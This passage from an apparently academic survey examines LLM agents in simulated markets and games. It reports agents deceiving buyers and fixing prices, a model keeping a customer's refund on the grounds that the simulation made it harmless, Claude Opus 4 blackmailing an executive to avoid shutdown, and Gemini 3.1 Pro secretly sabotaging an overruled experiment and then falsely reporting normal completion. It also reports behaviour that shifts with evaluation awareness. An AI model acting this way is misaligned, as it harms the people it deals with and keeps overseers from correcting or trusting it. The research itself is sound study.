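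| ERNIE 4.5 21B | −58 | −0.4% | 1.5% |

The two Gemini models made just over half of the profit earned by all twenty retailers, and eleven models made less than 2,000 each. Profit depended mostly on getting stock, as shown by its rank correlation of 0.88 with the share of demand filled. Although o3 filled the most demand, it earned little more than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's profit, apparently because it bid too much for its goods.

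Qwen3 30B-A3B earned nothing because it never produced a valid bid, so part of the gap has nothing to do with strategy. Zheng and colleagues did not include a program that made random but valid bids, which would have shown how much of the remaining gap reflects skill. They also always ran the same twenty models together, so the scores show which models did best against that group. Without the two Gemini models, more stock would have been left for the others, and the ranking might have changed.

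The retailer agents could see each other's slogans, which became very similar after the first round. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agents copied each other instead of working out what different customers wanted. However, the agents had little reason to tailor their slogans to customers, because the average fit between a model's slogans and the customers ranged only from 0.639 to 0.691. For a customer with a slogan sensitivity of 1, that difference makes the seller with the best fit about 5% more likely to be noticed than the one with the worst. The agents might also have converged without copying, because models trained on similar advertisements may write similar slogans. Hiding rivals' slogans would distinguish between the two explanations.

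### Price crashes, and firms told to prevent them

The pricing experiments mostly raised the worry that agents would keep prices too high. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports the opposite problem in a market where firms can go bankrupt. Five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each unit costs them $1, and about 30 customers arrive each day, look at a few firms and buy from the cheapest of those. A firm starts with $500, pays $2 a day in overhead plus a 5% tax on its cash, and leaves the market permanently when its cash falls below zero.

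The researchers ran each set-up three times. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those running on GPT-5.4. The final price averaged $3.42 in the Gemini markets and $3.69 in the GPT markets, because the few surviving firms could charge what they liked. No firm running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and prices there settled at about $1.94.

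Karten and colleagues blame firms that undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Selling below cost loses money today but can be worthwhile for a firm that expects to outlast its rivals. A firm selling 30 units a day at 90 cents loses $3, while a sole survivor selling the same number at $3.42 makes more than $70 before overhead and tax. The Gemini firms may therefore have been trying to gain a monopoly, though it was a poor gamble, because only two of fifteen survived. Their written reasoning might show whether they intended this or just kept matching the lowest price.

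A firm can also go bankrupt without anyone selling below cost. If it sells nothing and buys no stock, overhead and tax use up its $500 in about 51 days. When every customer can see all five firms, four of them could fail this way because the fifth is always a cent cheaper and has enough stock.

This helps explain why the first remedy worked only some of the time. Karten and colleagues used a "Stabilizing Firm" prompt to instruct some firms never to sell below cost or follow competitors' price cuts. Because these firms were following instructions, any improvement is not evidence that they worked out how to prevent a crash. When each customer saw only one firm, three stabilising firms out of five were enough to keep bankruptcies between 13% and 20%. But when customers saw all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the prompt. Karten and colleagues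 think that greater visibility speeds up undercutting. But a firm that charges slightly more than the cheapest seller gets no customers, and if it obeys the prompt, it can't cut its price to win them back.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning. The model played many simulated markets, and training adjusted its weights to make high-scoring choices more likely. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87% during training, and prices settled near $2.00. On the researchers' combined measure of stability, honesty, welfare and profit, the trained model scored 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4. But only the Qwen model had been trained for these markets, so the comparison mainly shows that the training worked.

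The training may only have replaced one habit with another. A firm that always charges about $2.00 is easy to exploit, because a rival can charge $1.99 and take every customer who sees both. The training opponents were fixed copies of the original model, so they could not learn to undercut that price. Karten and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested their agent against rivals that keep adapting.

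They also report that the survival rate of firms without the stabilising prompt rose from 0% to 68% during training. These firms may have responded to the trained firm's steady price by raising their own, or they may have kept undercutting and survived because the trained firm no longer competed for the same customers. The starting figure is also hard to interpret, because training began with all five firms as stabilisers and there were no other firms to survive or fail.

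### Sellers who know more than buyers

A second market in Agent Bazaar tests whether buyers can spot a dishonest seller that hides behind several names. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A single owner controls some of the sellers and passes off poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each name. Buyers see a description, a price and a rating. If a name's rating falls below 0.3, the owner replaces it with a new name that starts with a rating of 0.8. A poor car is worth $5,000 in the simulation, so a buyer who pays $45,000 for one described as nearly new loses $40,000.

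The buyers did fairly well. When nine of the twelve names were fake, the fraudulent owner took only 10% to 17% of the revenue, compared with about three-quarters if buyers had chosen at random. Buyers also made fewer bids as the number of fakes rose, from about ten a round with three fakes to six with nine, which is some evidence that they adapted to worse sellers. However, Karten and colleagues found that the buyers made poor use of the ratings. Honest sellers had near-perfect scores, while the fakes' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, so a buyer could have avoided many fakes by refusing low-rated sellers.

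With reinforcement learning, the share of fakes the buyer detected rose only from 88% to 92%, though the number of fakes also increased during training. The fraud was part of the design, so this market can't show whether sellers would choose to cheat.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, did give sellers that choice. In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A seller can make a good product for $4 or a poor one for $2, and can advertise either as good. The platform fixes the price at $8 for products advertised as good and $3 for those advertised as poor. Buyers learn the true quality only after paying, and then rate the seller.

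In some runs, sellers could also attach a warrant, meaning that they put up $8 to back a claim of good quality. A deceived buyer can challenge the claim for $1 and collect the $8. Each seller has $18 to spend on production per round, so its options are:

| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit | Seller's maximum profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $4 | $16 |
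| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | $1 | $9 |
| Sells a poor product as good, without a warrant | $6 | −$4 | $54 |
| Sells a poor product as good, with a warrant that the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 | A loss |

Over five runs with ratings alone, an average of 45.8 of 357 sales (about 13%) were deceptive. With warrants available, the average fell to 14 of 461.6 (about 3%). Total seller profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and the buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485.

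The agents exploit weaknesses in rating systems without being told to, as Lei and colleagues conclude, but far less than would be profitable. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's rating. If all ten sellers had lied about every product, they would have earned $5,400 in total, more than four times what they made. Lei and colleagues calculate the same benchmark in an appendix and note that the agents' stopping short of total deception is itself a finding about them.

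Some of this restraint came from the prompt, which included the claim that a higher rating may attract more buyers. Many sellers wrote about repairing their reputations, even though ratings never affected their sales and they had ten rounds to notice this. They seem to have relied on the incentive described in the prompt instead of inferring the real one.

The same problem affects the warrant result. The prompt described the penalty for a false claim and worked through examples, so the sellers didn't have to discover it. The penalty also applied only to products with a warrant. Since buyers also bought products without one, a seller could have lied about a product without a warrant and kept the full $6. The sellers lied less even though lying was still the most profitable option. Lei and colleagues take this to mean that the new rule changed how the agents reason. It may have, but through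 the prompt's description of the penalty. Enforcing the penalty without mentioning it in the prompt would show whether sellers can learn from losing money.

The sellers also did not interact strategically. Lei and colleagues prove that one seller's choices could not affect another's profit, because prices were fixed and everything sold. They plan to make demand scarce, which would force sellers to compete for the buyers' money.

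The agents' interview answers are weaker evidence than their sales. When asked to imagine that the current round was the last, every seller said it would switch to low quality. But the question offered only two answers, and selling a poor product isn't dishonest if the seller describes it correctly. Sellers could also erase their ratings and start again, and they did so about 11 times per run, which is stronger evidence than the interviews.

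### Eighteen traders and a mediator

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares a wider range of rules in a market without money. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 trade for 200 rounds. Each can produce one of three goods but benefits only from consuming the other two. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for consuming a unit it needs. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one of each good it needs therefore gains 4 points overall, while one that can't trade what it makes only loses points.

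When an agent receives an offer, it can accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Cheating lets it keep a unit that it can't use but might swap with someone else for another 3 points. It has to make that swap quickly, because a fifth of all stock spoils each round, rounded so that a single leftover unit is lost. The victim can stop trading with the cheat, but this is a weak punishment because the cheat can turn to someone else. Each agent can trade with seven to nine others, including at least three producers of each good it needs. Stronger punishment requires victims to warn the rest of the market.

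Ng and Shen told the agents in a prompt that they had no loyalty to anyone and should maximise only their own points. All agents could send messages and see how often each past partner had cheated. The researchers compared this basic market with seven versions that each added a formal rule, such as public reputation scores, binding contracts with a 6-point penalty for breach, costly sanctions, or the freedom to change trading partners. As each market ran, they added programmed cheats, first 4, then 8, then 16.

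The best rule was mediation, in which agents proposed and voted on instructions for a neutral mediator and could then hand individual trades over to it. One instruction they could choose had the mediator deliver both sides of the deal as agreed. Ng and Shen then tried to break this market with attackers that were also language models, and improved the attackers' prompt over six versions. The most damaging version reduced the honest agents' points by 13.3%, but trade never collapsed.

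Mediation can protect a market without making anyone more cooperative. Once both sides hand a trade to the mediator and it delivers the goods, neither can cheat on that trade. The simulation listed this option among the agents' possible actions and described the mediator in their context, so the agents only had to decide when to use it. That choice could reveal adaptation. An agent that uses the mediator only with strangers and known cheats is responding to its partners rather than following the safe routine of handing over every trade. Ng and Shen could also remove the mediator halfway through a run. Agents that had learned whom to trust should then keep trading with reliable partners and avoid the rest.

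## Experiments that vary the stakes inside the game

Market simulations tend to change the rivals, the rules and the payoffs together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the payoffs. Some simpler experiments change little besides the payoffs. They multiply every payoff, promise that a payoff will matter outside the game, or let losses build up until an agent is eliminated. However, these experiments are repeated games and gambles rather than markets.

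### Changing the units

The studies of payoff size use a prisoner's dilemma with penalties, which each player wants to keep low:

| Your penalty | The other picks A | The other picks B |
|---|---|---|
| You pick A | 6 | 0 |
| You pick B | 10 | 2 |

Option A is always the best response because a player who picks it loses less whatever the other player does (6 instead of 10 if the other picks A, and 0 instead of 2 if the other picks B). Two players who both pick A lose 6 each, while two who both pick B lose only 2 each, so B is the cooperative choice.

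Multiplying every penalty by a positive number λ leaves Option A as the best response, because its penalty is 6λ against 10λ for the alternative in one case, and 0 against 2λ in the other. Over ten rounds, every plan's total penalty is also multiplied by λ, so the plan with the smallest total penalty stays the same. In the pricing game, the grim-trigger threshold is one difference in profits divided by another, so λ cancels out.

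This reasoning assumes that players care only about the penalties. Suppose a player dislikes betrayal as much as a penalty of 3. In the table, betrayal reduces her penalty by 2 or 4. If λ is 0.1, the reduction is at most 0.4, so she cooperates, but if λ is 10, it is at least 20, so she betrays. A fixed dislike of betrayal can therefore make cooperation fall as the penalties grow, but it can't make cooperation rise.

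*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 in ten-round games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. GPT-4o betrayed more often as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large did so as they grew. Claude showed no clear pattern. With Vietnamese prompts and the smallest penalties, it seemed to misread the task and seek large penalties.

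Much of the same team ran a bigger version, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, with ten scale factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five newer models each played 10,000 ten-round games against themselves, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The researchers also varied the language and told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | As the penalties grew |
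|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | Dipped, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | Rose, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | Stayed high |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9% | 49.4% | Fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | Rose steeply |

A change of units shifted Grok's cooperation rate by 63.6 percentage points. A fixed preference for cooperation might explain Qwen's small decline, but not the increases for Grok and GPT. Because the models moved in different directions, the average across all five varied by only 15.4 percentage points. Three of the models each varied by more than that.

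When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish, the opposite of what one would expect. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish.

This reversal could occur if a model misreads the penalties as rewards. Option B then gives 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, so it becomes the selfish choice. Option A, which gives both players 6 when both choose it, becomes the cooperative one. A selfish model that made this mistake would pick B, and the researchers would record that as cooperation. They checked that the program scored the game correctly, but not that the models understood it. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also listed penalties and then asked the player to maximise a reward. That inconsistency can't explain all the results, because four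 of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

The paper suggests four other explanations, which may overlap and which the experiment can't separate. The story and the character instruction don't grow with the penalties, so their relative weight changes. Models see fractions less often than whole numbers and break them into different pieces of text. Companies train their models differently after the initial training on text. The models may also have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes.

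The five models' moves show only limited adaptation to the other player. Each model's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, and Qwen was less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

### Gambles with a promise attached

A gamble can show whether the supposed consequences of a payoff affect a choice, though it can't test strategy because it has no second player. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, the research group Rethink Priorities offered models a choice between a coin flip and a sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which a model switches from the coin flip to the sure amount. If a model will take $8 instead of a coin flip that pays $10 on average, it is giving up $2 to avoid the risk.

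One test used dollar gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average payoff in exchange for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24% at the highest. At 24%, it would take about $7.6 million for certain over a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million. The share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, valued the gambles within 4% of their average payoff at all stakes.

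Unlike the changes in the prisoner's dilemma, this caution is consistent with the theory, because a person can reasonably be more careful with millions than with tens. But it is odd given that the money was imaginary. In Holt and Laury's experiments, people became much more careful with large real prizes but not with large hypothetical ones. These models treated hypothetical money more as people treat real money, perhaps because they learned from text about people handling real money.

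Another test replaced dollars with tokens in a gamble worth ten tokens on average. The tokens had no use at first, and the prompt specified only whether they belonged to the model, another AI or a person. Ownership alone changed some choices. Kimi K3 would accept a guaranteed 9.60 tokens instead of the gamble when the tokens were its own, but only 7.76 when they belonged to a person.

The researchers then promised that the tokens would earn extra processor cores or stronger steering toward helpfulness for the model or another AI, or money for a person. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these promises, and GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none. Twenty of 42 usable comparisons showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. Opus 5 became more cautious whenever an AI would receive the cores or the steering, while Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money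 for a person.

The payoffs in all these results were stated but not delivered. No one allocated cores, applied steering or paid dollars. The paper describes the token test as "not an attempt to convince the model that the payoffs will be delivered". The results show how models respond to the story attached to a stated payoff.

Gemini's response to the stakes is more convincing than Opus's. Gemini's certainty equivalent hardly moved when the researchers reworded a similar token gamble without changing the choice, but it fell by 0.67 tokens when the tokens became money for a person. Opus's certainty equivalent moved by 1.20 tokens when its own purposeless tokens became a person's tokens worth money. But changes in layout moved it by similar amounts, 0.95 tokens when the researchers swapped the two options and 1.46 when they switched between showing the sure amounts together and one at a time.

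Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Opus model, could not complete the test. It refused every question about its own tokens, even when the tokens had no purpose. It refused 89% of questions about its own autonomy when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

In most model families, newer versions followed the average payoff more closely than older ones and were less influenced by the story. The share of GPT's payoff-maximising answers that ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model that ignores the scenario may behave the same way when told that a loss is real simply because it makes the same calculation.

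### Betting with an invented currency

When a model bets repeatedly from a bankroll, unlike in a single gamble, losing one bet leaves less for the next. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In half of the runs they only made predictions, and in the other half they also bet on each one, starting with a million units of an invented currency called LLMCoin. They could stake up to 100,000 coins per bet at even odds, and had to stop if they ran out.

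Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.089). From the first round to the last, accuracy rose 12 percentage points with betting and 2.9 points without it. Part of that gap comes from the bettors' worse start, since they were about four points behind in the first round and about five points ahead in the last.

The bettors may simply have learned which models were usually right. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two got 22% and 38% right. A bettor that always backed the four strong models and bet against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time without reading a question. The bettors reached 87% in the last round, and one of them bet against the weak models every time.

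The size of the bets was more informative. Predictions backed by 1,000 coins or less were right 74% of the time, while those backed by at least 40,000 coins were right 99% of the time (168 of 170). Todasco sees this as the main result, since the size of a bet shows a level of confidence that a yes or no doesn't. The betting was also cautious. Large bets were rare, whereas a bettor interested only in average winnings would put the maximum on each of its surest predictions until its money ran out.

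This experiment can't show that the prospect of losing coins improved the predictions, because the betting prompt differed in other ways too. It called the model an expert gambler instead of a careful forecaster, told it to maximise its coins, and reported a running balance. No bettor came close to bankruptcy, since none finished a round with fewer coins than it had started with. The bettors also never traded with each other or changed the odds, so this was not a market, although the paper's subtitle calls it a fake prediction market.

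### A reserve that runs out

Agents did go bankrupt in the experiment by Downes and colleagues, which compared stated payoffs with a reserve that agents had to keep above zero. It used 540 agents, 180 each on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro. A third of each model's agents had the reserve, a third had stated payoffs, and a third read the same story with no explanation of what the supplies were for. In each of eight periods, an agent could take between 0 and 36 units from the group's store.

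The reserve reduced the last-period increase for Llama's agents as well as Claude's. Llama's agents took 9.2 more units in the last period than in the middle of the game with stated payoffs, but only 0.6 more with a reserve, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They may have taken less because they already had enough to finish and had no use for more, rather than because the reserve made them more restrained.

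Nova's agents responded to the reserve in the right direction, but too late. With stated payoffs, they took about two units less each period. With a reserve, they took slightly more each period, but they had started so low that 32% went bankrupt, mostly in periods five to seven. An agent that went bankrupt in period five had averaged 10 units or less, well under the 13.75 it needed to survive.

Claude's bankruptcies may have mattered less than Nova's. An agent that took 13.4 units every period, the average for those that failed, would have 3.8 units left after seven periods and run out in the eighth, by which point only a questionnaire remained. Nova's bankruptcies ended play up to three periods early, so they are better evidence that agents neglected their own survival.

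No agent had to go bankrupt, because taking 20 units a period would have covered the running costs indefinitely. The store couldn't run out permanently either, because it refilled to 30 units even after the agents had emptied it. Every Claude group ended with exactly 30 units. The refill rule produces this result whenever a group takes more than the store holds, so the matching totals don't show coordination.

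Downes and colleagues acknowledge that no agent's choice affected another's outcome, so the conflict between the agent and its group existed only in the prompt.

After the game, the surviving agents said how much they would take if the others took various amounts. When the others took little, Llama agents with stated payoffs would take 30 units or more, while those with a reserve would take about 18. Nova's answers fell by 8.8 units, and Claude's did not change. Llama's 18 units are a little more than an agent needed to survive, so the model may simply have calculated that requirement from the prompt. The most restrained agents had gone bankrupt before they could answer, though Downes and colleagues calculate that their absence biases the results against the hypothesis.

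None of the agents said it would take the maximum regardless of what the others did. In a similar experiment on people, using a different game, about 30% were free riders, who contribute nothing and benefit from what others contribute. Downes and colleagues consider the absence of free riders among the agents important, but acknowledge that their design could explain it, because there was nothing to free-ride on.

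### Can a predictor have anything to lose?

Downes and colleagues have a more general reason to doubt that language models can stand in for traders or voters. Their argument can be set out as follows:

Premise 1: Cooperation, betrayal and punishment exist only between parties that could do better for themselves at the others' expense.

Premise 2: A party can do better or worse only if it bears the consequences of what happens.

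The events in a text have no consequences for a model trained to predict it. The model's training score depends on how well it predicts the next word, not on who wins or loses in the story.

Premise 4: A payoff in the prompt doesn't give the model an interest, because it is only more text to respond to.

Conclusion: A language model in a simulation imitates parties with something at stake and is not one of them.

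They add that text describes what people did but rarely what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A model can therefore learn how traders talk about a price war without learning what each alternative would have earned. They expect cooperation learned this way to be fragile, because it can't adapt to a new kind of cheating.

The first two premises are close to definitions, so accepting them tells us little about behaviour. The doubtful step is the inference that an agent with no interests cannot adapt. Downes and colleagues distinguish consequences that carry forward, an objective that an agent pursues, and learning that changes the agent. They concede that a model whose weights never change can still pursue an objective. If so, it can punish a cheat whenever punishment serves that objective, even if it has nothing to lose. GPT-5.2 did something similar in Tran and Yu's pricing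 market, where it matched price cuts when future profit counted and mostly stopped when only current profit counted.

The third premise also describes only part of how companies train current models. After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning, which changes it based on scores for its own answers. Downes and colleagues reply that being scored as a helpful assistant gives the model no interest in how a simulated fisherman fares. That is a fair reply for helpfulness scores, but it doesn't cover models trained inside the market. In Agent Bazaar and in Tran and Yu's experiments, the results of play in a simulated market changed the weights of small models, so those models did bear consequences during training.

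Downes and colleagues would welcome such training. They predict that only agents trained on the consequences of their own choices will produce a human mixture of cooperators, free riders and punishers. The pricing results give this prediction little support so far, since most of the small models that Tran and Yu trained did not learn to deter price cuts. Such training may be necessary for strategic behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee it.

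Training also creates a dilemma for the argument. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so a trained seller that loses $500 in a test is no more affected than an untrained one. If only present consequences count, neither seller has a stake, and the training that Downes and colleagues recommend wouldn't supply one. If past consequences are enough, a model can have a stake in an outcome that will never affect it. We would then need a way to decide which kinds of past training count, and we couldn't dismiss the scores that commercial models receive just because they came before the game.

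Models can acquire some sensitivity to payoffs without being trained on payoffs. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and compared their choices with those of a calculator that always picks the higher average payoff. Among the leading commercial models, the choices of reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with the calculator's, and those of conversational models less than 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for most of this difference. Such training rewards correct answers to maths problems rather than winnings from gambles.

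Downes and colleagues can explain this. They expect better reasoning to push models toward whatever the stated payoffs reward, whether cooperation or betrayal. But if they are right, a model with no interests can still respond to incentives as a competent trader would, which is most of what a market simulation needs.

They also consider several rival explanations for why models cooperate so much and so uniformly, and find mode collapse the most plausible. In mode collapse, a model keeps giving its most typical answer. Every agent in a given condition received the same prompt, so mode collapse would explain the missing free riders at least as well as a lack of interests does. Giving the agents different backgrounds and preferences would be an easy way to test this. If free riders then appeared, the argument would lose some of its best evidence.

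Another possibility is that companies train their models to be too agreeable. In that case, models should betray more before this training than after it. Downes and colleagues cite a study of Llama-3-8B that found the opposite, with the original model more inclined to cooperate. That counts against the explanation, but the study compared only one pair of models in one game.

The problem may also lie in the simulated environments, as Li and Tao have argued, in which case better environments would bring models closer to people. The 540-agent study can't test this, because its environment lacked the conflict it described. It offers some evidence against the view that stated payoffs are enough, since Llama and Nova gave different answers once they had a reserve. But the extra arithmetic might also explain that change.

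The remaining disagreement is about what a simulation is for. Some researchers don't mind if the individual agents are all alike, as long as the group behaves like a group of people overall. Downes and colleagues accept this for topics such as the spread of a rumour, but not for bargaining or cooperation, where they think individual motives are what is being studied.

Another difficulty for the theory is that people free-ride in laboratory experiments for trivial sums. If a few dollars are enough, the size of the stake can't be what matters. Downes and colleagues reply that people come to the laboratory after a lifetime of competing for money and protecting their reputations. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test with a prompt or a simulated bank balance, since neither can provide that history.

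### The same test in a market

Some of these effects also appear in markets, for example when Tran and Yu changed the units of price or Garra introduced expected damages. But those experiments did not compare a market where losses accumulate with the same market where they don't.

Firms can go bankrupt in Vending-Bench Arena and Agent Bazaar, but neither has a matching version in which they can't. MemeEconomy comes closer because it varied a threat of removal, but the result it reports is about harmful conduct, not how agents competed.

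The standard pricing market could provide the missing comparison. Suppose two sellers each pay $20 a day in overhead, and one has $50 in cash while the other has $500. If both price at cost, the poorer seller goes bankrupt on the third day, and the richer one can then charge the monopoly price. A threat to start such a price war is credible only if bankruptcy removes a seller from the market, so agents that adapt should set different prices with that rule than without it.

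In a third version, the sellers would see the same falling balances but be told that nobody will be removed. If the poorer seller still gives way just as quickly, it is responding to the falling balance rather than the risk of bankruptcy.

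## How behaviour changes when a model thinks the situation is not real

An agent can face a large loss and still doubt that the loss will fall on anyone. The size of a stake and belief in it are separate variables, and simple arithmetic shows how they might combine. Suppose a vending agent owes a customer $3.50 for a faulty item, and counts the customer's loss and annoyance as a harm worth $10. If the agent puts the chance that the customer is simulated at s, the expected harm of keeping the money is:

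(1 − s) × $10

An agent that is sure the customer is real pays the refund, because refusing would cost the customer $10 and save the agent only $3.50. An agent that thinks the customer is more than 65% likely to be simulated keeps the money. If the customer's loss were ten times as large, the agent would pay unless it thought that probability was above 96.5%. If it were certain the customer was simulated, no loss would be large enough to make it pay.

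Language models don't necessarily reason this way. In Rethink Priorities' gambles, several models became more cautious as the sums rose, although the money was imaginary. We therefore need evidence about how agents behave when they think a situation isn't real, and most of it comes from settings other than markets.

### Simulated, tested, or both

Simulation awareness is a model's stated or measured belief that its surroundings are simulated. Evaluation awareness is its belief that someone is testing it. People can have either one without the other. A hobbyist using a flight simulator knows that the plane isn't real but doesn't think anyone is testing them. A waiter may suspect that a diner is a critic reviewing the restaurant, while knowing that the food and the bill are real.

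*Trilemma* (2026) studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. It classifies an agent as simulation-aware if the agent's reasoning treats the environment as simulated but never treats the situation, the people or the data as built for it. Such agents have usually noticed that the clock advances with each tool call. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 notes that each action by a vending agent uses up a significant amount of simulated time, so these agents could pick up the same clue.

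Believing that the customers are simulated gives an agent different reasons to act than believing that the run is being graded. If the customers are simulated, cheating them hurts nobody. If someone is grading the run, the agent might expect cheating to lower its grade, or to raise it if only profit counts.

An agent can write that it is in a simulation and then act as it would have anyway, or it can act on that belief without writing it down. A remark in its reasoning therefore can't show that the belief changed its behaviour. Showing that requires comparing runs where the agent holds the belief with runs where it doesn't.

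### Refunds, rules and the Sherman Act

The remarks from the vending simulations are still useful because they show how agents use the idea that a situation is not real. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", according to Andon Labs. The customer had asked for a refund on a defective item, as company co-founder Petersson explained in the talk *Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs thinks Fable 5 often excused its misconduct this way because it knew its actions hurt no one in the real world.

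Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, came close to the same decision without mentioning a simulation in the reasoning that Anthropic reprints. It had promised a $3.50 refund to a customer called Bonnie and not sent it. It changes its mind several times, considering that every dollar counts, that a false confirmation would be dishonest, and that answering more emails would cost more than the refund. It finally leans toward keeping the money. Fable 5 might likewise have considered keeping the money even if it had thought the customer was real, and used the simulation as a convenient justification.

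Fable 5's reasoning about prices also suggests that doubt that the market was real wasn't the main cause of its misconduct. Early in one run it ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later it considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". It already thought the market was simulated when it refused, so that belief alone can't explain the change. Its stated reason was that it and a rival were losing money by undercutting each other by pennies, so it seems to have been responding mainly to payoffs.

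Claude Opus 4.8 looked to the simulation's rules to decide what it could do. It joined one price agreement after noting that coordinating prices by message was allowed "in this sim". It declined another as probably against the rules, which Andon Labs interpreted as a guess about how the simulation might punish it. That may be right, but the sentence Andon Labs quotes doesn't mention a simulation, and a cautious manager at a real firm could have written it.

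An agent that believes it is in a simulation could therefore become more or less willing to mistreat customers. It may feel free to do so if it reasons that no real people are harmed, or it may hold back if it reasons that the simulation's designers could have programmed a fine. The same agent can do both in a single run, depending on which thought comes up.

Some refusals don't fit either pattern. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in the July Arena Claude Opus 5 proposed dividing the market so that each agent would sell different products. It then rejected a price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Its caution was at best uneven, since dividing a market can violate the same law. The Sherman Act doesn't apply to simulated vending machines. Opus 5 may have thought the market was real at that moment, or it may have learned to refuse anything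 that looks like a textbook cartel, in any setting.

### The fraud that Fable 5 refused

Fable 5 refused on ethical grounds to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company doesn't consider this fraud worse than some of what the model was willing to do. If the model excused any misconduct because it thought the situation wasn't real, it should have been as willing to cheat a simulated insurer as a simulated customer.

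Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour rather than how much harm it would do in reality. Outright fraud is easier to flag than a tacit price agreement or a bluff to a supplier. The company calls this reading speculative and warns against concluding too much from one evaluation.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained the model harder against fraud than against sharp bargaining, which is common in ordinary business. The attempts to elicit fraud may also have revealed the test, since an agent that finds an unusually inviting opportunity to defraud an insurer has good reason to suspect it is being tested. In that case, evaluation awareness would explain the refusal, while simulation awareness would explain the refund remark.

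Changing the chance of detection would help decide between these explanations. Andon Labs could tell agents that an auditor reads every message about prices but that nobody checks insurance claims. If the risk of detection determines what Fable 5 is willing to do, it should stop colluding and start making false claims. If it has learned that fraud is forbidden, it should still refuse to make them.

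### Sorting runs by stated belief

Researchers can go beyond single remarks by running the same scenario many times and comparing the runs in which the model considers it real with those in which it doesn't. Anthropic did this in its June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for harmful acts that a model chooses independently while working as an agent. In the best-known scenario, a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test.

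Opus 4 behaved much better when it doubted that the scenario was real, which is the opposite of what Fable 5's excuse would suggest. This may be because Opus 4 suspected that its conduct was being tested, and not just that it was in a simulation with no victims.

But the model formed its own belief in each run, so the comparison can't show that belief caused the difference. Reading the emails sceptically may lead the model both to doubt that the situation is real and to refrain from blackmail. A model already inclined to blackmail may also conclude that the situation is real because that makes the threat worth sending.

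*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) made a similar comparison and found almost no gap. In its scenario, an AI agent runs experiments at an AI company and has objected to one that would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead overrules the objection and schedules the experiment. The agent can comply, refuse, stop the experiment openly, or tamper with it in secret.

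Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In one, it zeroed out the data that would have altered the model, then reported that the run had completed normally. In 12 runs, it wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation. It secretly tampered in 7 of those 12 (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, the true difference could easily be more than 30 percentage points in either direction.

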